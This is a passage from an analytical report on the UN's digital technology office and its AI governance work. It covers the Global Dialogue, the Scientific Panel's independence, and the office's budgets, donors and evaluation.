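The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement in their summary. AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity rather than just gain access to the technology. Gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power require sustained investment. Human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Finally, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate because every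 country belongs to it.

The co-chairs presented the four points as their own observations, and few delegations would reject any of them, but they do not settle which priority should come first. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building highest, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

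The United States attended despite its vote in February, but only at working level. A White House adviser argued for faster adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

### Gill's case for the design

Eleven days after the Dialogue, Gill spoke at a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai and called for stronger international cooperation based on science, inclusive policy and capacity-building. Each matched something the UN was then building: the Panel for science, the Dialogue for policy and the planned network of training centres for capacity-building.

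When the Preliminary Report came out, Gill said in a statement published by the United Nations that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, he said, it can put people out of work and leave communities dependent on systems designed without them in mind. He thought the Panel had put these problems into a shared scientific language for the first time, so that they were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

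The Panel reviews research that others have done and does not repeat their experiments, so "verified" is too strong a word. A shared summary is still useful to a government with no AI experts of its own, but its findings are only as reliable as the studies behind them.

In an interview at the Shanghai conference, *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*, Gill (2026) argued that people should not judge the training network's size against the vast sums invested in AI. He said the network mattered because countries could build their abilities by learning from one another instead of waiting passively or relying only on outside help. That is a fair defence of a training network, but learning from one another does not give countries computing power. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries,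 asked for financing and measurable progress.

### How independent is the Panel?

Even supporters of the Panel had concerns about its independence. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, has a plenary of member states that sets its rules, but the AI panel's members had to write their own. Oweke said this would be difficult for 40 people who mostly meet online and hardly know the UN, and also noted that four of them worked mainly for large American technology companies.

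A week after the Preliminary Report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not yet shown how it protected its independence. They pointed out that the Panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts given, any conditions attached, or its members' declarations of interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

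They also thought the members had played down their disagreements. The Panel has a mandate to document both consensus and dispute, yet it described the report as a broad consensus and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. A government reading the report cannot tell which findings divided the experts, and cannot easily tell how far to trust the figures on what AI can do, many of which come from the companies that build the systems.

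Some of these concerns have partial answers. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government and say they had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could filter the reports, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The resolution contains no such step. But none of this shows how the Panel deals with a member whose employer sells the systems under discussion. Publishing the declarations would be a simple improvement.

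Their last request is for a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has a policy mandate of its own. A partial one already exists. The drafting staff from UN University answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, though they must keep to the secretariat's timelines and share what they produce.

ODET's other work makes the request reasonable. In May 2026, while the Panel was preparing its report, the office opened an AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia to help countries make their rules compatible and put them into practice. The office therefore promotes particular ways of governing AI while also organising a neutral review of the evidence. Spain hosts the lab, helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, hosted the Panel's Madrid meeting and is one of its three government donors. Nothing suggests that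 Spain influenced the findings, but pooled funding, which the Umeå researchers also recommend, would make any such suspicion easier to dismiss.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the Panel's report warned about the power of a few companies while encouraging developing countries to adopt AI, which usually means buying those companies' chips, cloud services and models. That tension is real, but his complaint that the Panel failed to recommend reforms is less fair, because governments had forbidden it to prescribe policy. He also treated the Global Fund for AI as the Panel's answer, although Guterres is the one who has been asking governments for it.

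### Expectations of the next Dialogue

Critics of the Dialogue have mostly questioned its purpose. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants gave it mixed but generally constructive reviews. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance worldwide, while others found the talk abstract. In a keynote at the meeting, a representative of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, reported feeling "a bit uneasy". The speaker said governments were still trying to get digital governance right and were now under great pressure to leap ahead to AI (APC, 2026). The network wanted them to learn from existing forums, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

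In a joint account of the meeting, other civic groups asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" in the summary, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of agreement includes a ban.

The UN replies that the Dialogue is deliberately not a negotiation. A summary by the co-chairs allows every country to take part on an equal footing without bargaining over a text, and understanding can build from year to year. This is a reasonable way to begin, particularly with the United States opposed to the whole exercise, but it is harder to defend if the second meeting produces another list that everyone can accept.

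The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, took up the role in October 2026. They will have to write a summary and also lead the consultations on common understandings, where governments will face the disagreements that López and Tammsaar could leave open.

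## What is known about the office's effectiveness

Governments can judge ODET by its outputs (such as reports and meetings), by how well UN agencies work together, and by what governments and companies do differently because of it. Outputs are easy to count, but an office can deliver every report on time without changing anything outside the UN. Changes in behaviour matter most but are the hardest to trace to ODET, because many larger bodies work on the same problems. Most published evidence is about outputs, and much of it comes from the office or from people who raise money for its projects.

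### What the published results measure

In *Who we are*, UN ODET promises to reduce duplication between UN agencies and turn digital commitments into "impact on the ground". In November 2025, it gave governments figures on the size of its working group and the number of milestones it led or supported. These figures don't show whether it has achieved those aims, because an agency can join a working group with little effort and some milestones require only a published document.

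Guterres wanted the whole Secretariat to show results more concretely. In his foreword to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), he wrote that more than 70 per cent of its numerical targets aimed for an improvement of 10 per cent or more. The value of such a target depends on what it measures. For example, holding 10 per cent more meetings on digital policy would look like progress for ODET, but the small delegations that have to attend them might not see it as an improvement.

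The Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report for 2025 gives the fullest account of ODET's projects. The fund's own secretariat wrote it, partly to attract donors, and Gill chairs the fund's steering committee.

| Result for 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 people from 75 countries attended UN Open Source Week | Output |
| More than 200 people attended a session on the digital infrastructure safeguards, and eight research grants followed | Output |
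| More than 15 UN entities presented their work on the portal | Coordination |
| Brazil and South Africa made political commitments to adopt the safeguards | Governments' intentions |
| Nine countries were applying the safeguards | Governments' behaviour |

ODET shares credit for the safeguards with UNDP, and a commitment to adopt them is weaker evidence of effectiveness than a working system. The portal looks less impressive beside the working group, which had more than 35 members. By these rough figures, the number of UN entities that presented projects in ODET's database was less than half the number that attended the group's meetings.

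The fund's secretariat also claims that without the fund, the UN's engagement would have been "absent entirely at the municipal level", yet the activity it describes for 2025 is a public conversation with two mayors at Digital Cooperation Day. The UN already has an agency for cities, UN-Habitat, which launched the mayors' project with ODET.

The secretariat says its AI project contributed to the adoption of resolution 79/325. The project kept experts and policy-makers in touch while governments negotiated, which may have helped. But governments led the talks and settled the text, so it is hard to give the office much credit for the outcome.

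The secretariat gives no example of a company that changed a product or policy because of this work. It also describes no project on data governance, although that is one of the Compact's five objectives and the fund has a category for it.

### Staff and money

ODET had few staff for this work. The Advisory Committee had asked for the office's structure to be reassessed in the next budget. In May 2025, shortly after member states rejected ten new posts, Guterres proposed three. He also sought an extra $341,000 for the office's work on the Pact, while $65,700 in one-off spending ended.

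In March, while the UN was short of cash, the Secretary-General launched UN80, a programme of reform and cost-cutting. By September he had to revise his budget request. His *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) set out a regular budget 15.1 per cent smaller than in 2025, with 18.8 per cent fewer posts.

| ODET's regular budget | Approved for 2025 | First proposal for 2026 | Revised proposal for 2026 |
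|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Cost of posts | $1,290,900 | $1,617,800 | $1,492,000 |
| Consultants | $105,900 | $40,200 | $0 |
| Staff travel | $133,100 | $133,100 | $38,100 |
| Other costs | $93,300 | $107,400 | $81,700 |
| Total | $1,623,200 | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 |

The 2025 total is $80,200 higher than the sum in the December 2024 resolution, possibly because the UN adjusts its budgets for changes in pay and exchange rates.

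ODET faced smaller cuts than the rest of the Secretariat. Its revised budget was 0.7 per cent below the 2025 level, and it would still gain two posts. Another office connected with the Pact, for a special envoy for future generations, never opened. Guterres had planned five posts and $1,062,800 for it, but he dropped the request after the Advisory Committee objected to creating another Under-Secretary-General post.

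Most of the savings came from money ODET's staff would use to do their jobs. The travel budget fell by 71 per cent, the consultants' budget fell to zero, and the office would lose its only administrative assistant. The UN Secretary-General presented the loss of the assistant as a way to focus on programmes rather than administration, but in an office this small the policy staff will have to do the administrative work. He also expected fewer substantive meetings and planned to hold them online where possible, which is a real loss for an office that works mainly by bringing people together.

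The General Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. In an accompanying resolution, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the Assembly refused ODET a junior post for an associate programme management officer and asked Guterres to protect openings for people early in their careers.

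Without that post, the September plan comes to seven posts, one more than in 2025, if member states accepted the rest of it. They had refused ODET new staff in two successive budgets, though far fewer in the second.

Even an approved post may stay empty because of the UN's cash shortage. The UN began 2025 with a cash deficit of $135 million and $760 million in unpaid contributions from the year before. It restricted spending from the start of the year to avoid defaulting on its payments, and warned that limits on hiring would harm its programmes.

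The location of the staff has not changed much. The Advisory Committee wanted a regional presence, but ODET now lists offices in New York, Geneva and Valencia, none of them in a developing country.

### Donors since the office opened

ODET still needs donations for much of its project work. The size of the Digital Cooperation Fund is an imperfect guide to the office's income because other UN bodies share the money. All twelve of the fund's donors first committed money between November 2023 and October 2024, before ODET opened as a permanent office. The fund had gained no new donors by March 2026, and the only later commitment listed is a further one from an existing donor in September 2025.

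There is little evidence so far that a firmer legal footing would make fundraising easier. However, donors also supported ODET's work in other ways. Japan and Spain, for example, are not on the fund's list but helped pay for the Panel. A permanent office may also attract donors slowly, and many governments were cutting their aid budgets at the time.

The fund needed to raise money much faster to carry out its plans for 2026. Its teams were seeking $4 million for the safeguards, $2 million for the work with mayors and $1.5 million for open-source software. The total, $7.5 million, was nearly as much as donors had committed since the fund began.

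Donations also paid for a project that linked Geneva's agencies with the UN in New York, and the Digital Cooperation Fund sought new investment to continue it. If the money runs out, the office will have to do this coordination with its small core staff or do less of it.

### The May 2026 evaluation

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) covered ODET in its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), which examined how 41 parts of the Secretariat used digital technology to improve their own work between January 2020 and June 2025. The evaluation left out digital cooperation, which is most of ODET's work, because that work is directed at the outside world. The study period also included only the office's first six months, so the evaluation cannot settle whether the office is effective.

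Some of the findings still bear on the office's work. In a survey that drew 2,259 replies from Secretariat staff, the evaluators asked which document was most relevant to digital transformation. Of the respondents, 36 per cent did not know and 22 per cent chose the Global Digital Compact, more than chose any other document. The Compact is not mainly about modernising the Secretariat, so staff seem to have heard of it without being sure what it is for. This is a problem for the office, which has to explain it to them.

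The evaluators also gathered details of 1,217 digital initiatives. Many of the tools could not work with one another or be reused elsewhere. Most initiatives lacked structured ways to measure results, and many relied on donations, which left their long-term upkeep uncertain. The Secretariat's technology office and the Secretary-General's Executive Office lead the Secretariat's internal digital work, so these are not mainly ODET's failures.

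However, ODET's own projects have some of the same weaknesses. The portal counts initiatives without showing what they achieved, and the Geneva project depends on grants. Among other improvements, OIOS suggested an organisation-wide system for measuring the performance of digital transformation. Governments would learn more from an evaluation of digital cooperation that asked the agencies in ODET's working group what they had changed because of it than from another count of projects.

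### Judgements of ODET and of the UN

Most outside critics have written about the UN's role in AI or about the Panel, not about ODET. The Umeå researchers and Oweke both mentioned ODET's place in the Panel's secretariat, but they focused on the Panel's independence and governments' preferences, not on how well the office did its job.

Governments' decisions are better evidence of how far they trust the office. They refused it most of the new posts it wanted, removed its name from the resolution on the Panel and assigned UNGIS to write the joint road map. Guterres, however, let ODET coordinate the Panel's secretariat and shielded it from the worst of the UN80 cuts. The governments' decisions do not prove that ODET performed badly, because governments had reasons to save money and spread work across the agencies whatever they thought of Gill's team. Guterres was not a neutral judge of the office,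 since he had proposed it.

Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that other bodies were better placed than the UN to put rules on cross-border data into practice. Its examples were the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. It accepted that the UN's power to bring countries together could shape global norms, but warned that the UN might end up endorsing laws that require companies to keep data inside a country.

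The trade group's members benefit when data can move freely across borders, so its idea of a constructive UN reflects their interests. Still, it is right that a smaller group of countries with similar laws can agree on detailed rules more easily than the whole UN can. But most developing countries belong to neither organisation, and they may have good reasons to want different rules.

### Does the UN have any leverage over AI?

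A more basic criticism is that the UN cannot influence the countries and companies that build the most powerful AI. Evidence for this includes the dominance of the United States and China in computing power and the American vote against the Panel's appointment. Neither ODET nor the Dialogue can order an American company to share information, delay a product or pay for training in poorer countries.

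The usual defense of the office is that only the UN includes every country. The first Dialogue drew more than five times as many countries as the World AI Cooperation Organization had founding members. Governments without a major AI company or much computing power may have few places other than a UN meeting to question the countries that have both. But attendance doesn't measure the office's effect on policy, and coming to Geneva did not oblige any government to change its policy.

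China's behaviour suggests that the UN still has some influence. China helped found a separate organisation in Shanghai but also nominated centres for the UN's training network, so it appears to want a say in both. This gives the UN access to one of the two leading AI powers, but no control over what Chinese companies build. The Shanghai organisation could also draw governments' attention and money away from the UN if it offers developing countries practical help sooner.

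The American position is harder for the UN to overcome, and a better-staffed ODET would probably not have changed it. The American delegate objected to any UN involvement in AI governance, not to the quality of Gill's work, so it would be unfair to count the vote as a failure of the office. ODET also deserves only limited credit for the turnout in Geneva, because other agencies led that work.

ODET probably has a better chance of influencing governments that buy and regulate digital systems than those whose companies build the most advanced ones. A country that uses the safeguards when it designs a digital identity system can demand better protections from its suppliers. Helping countries do this is a much smaller goal than governing AI worldwide, but an office of about seven people has some hope of achieving it, and governments could check the results.

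### A new Secretary-General

The office depends heavily on the Secretary-General's support, and Guterres's successor takes over on 1 January 2027. Under-Secretaries-General serve at the Secretary-General's discretion, so the new Secretary-General can keep Gill or appoint someone else. Replacing Gill would not end the office, because the General Assembly established it.

The rank of the job is less secure. In the December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose, in the 2028 budget, markedly reducing the number of the UN's most senior posts or reclassifying them. It also asked for existing officials to take on new responsibilities where possible, including by holding two jobs at once. The Assembly did not single out ODET, but an Under-Secretary-General in charge of roughly six other people is an obvious candidate for savings.

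A future Secretary-General could give the office to an official who already runs another department, or put someone of lower rank in charge. Either would save money but weaken coordination. Many UN agencies have their own governing bodies and far more staff than ODET, and a junior director would find it harder to get their leaders' attention. But Gill's rank alone has not secured their cooperation. Coordination also relies on the steering committee that the Secretary-General chairs, so a Secretary-General who took little interest in digital policy could weaken ODET without cutting its budget.

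The new Secretary-General will have to prepare the 2028 budget during 2027, the same year governments review the Compact and the working group's terms expire. Decisions about the office's leadership may therefore come before governments finish judging its work.
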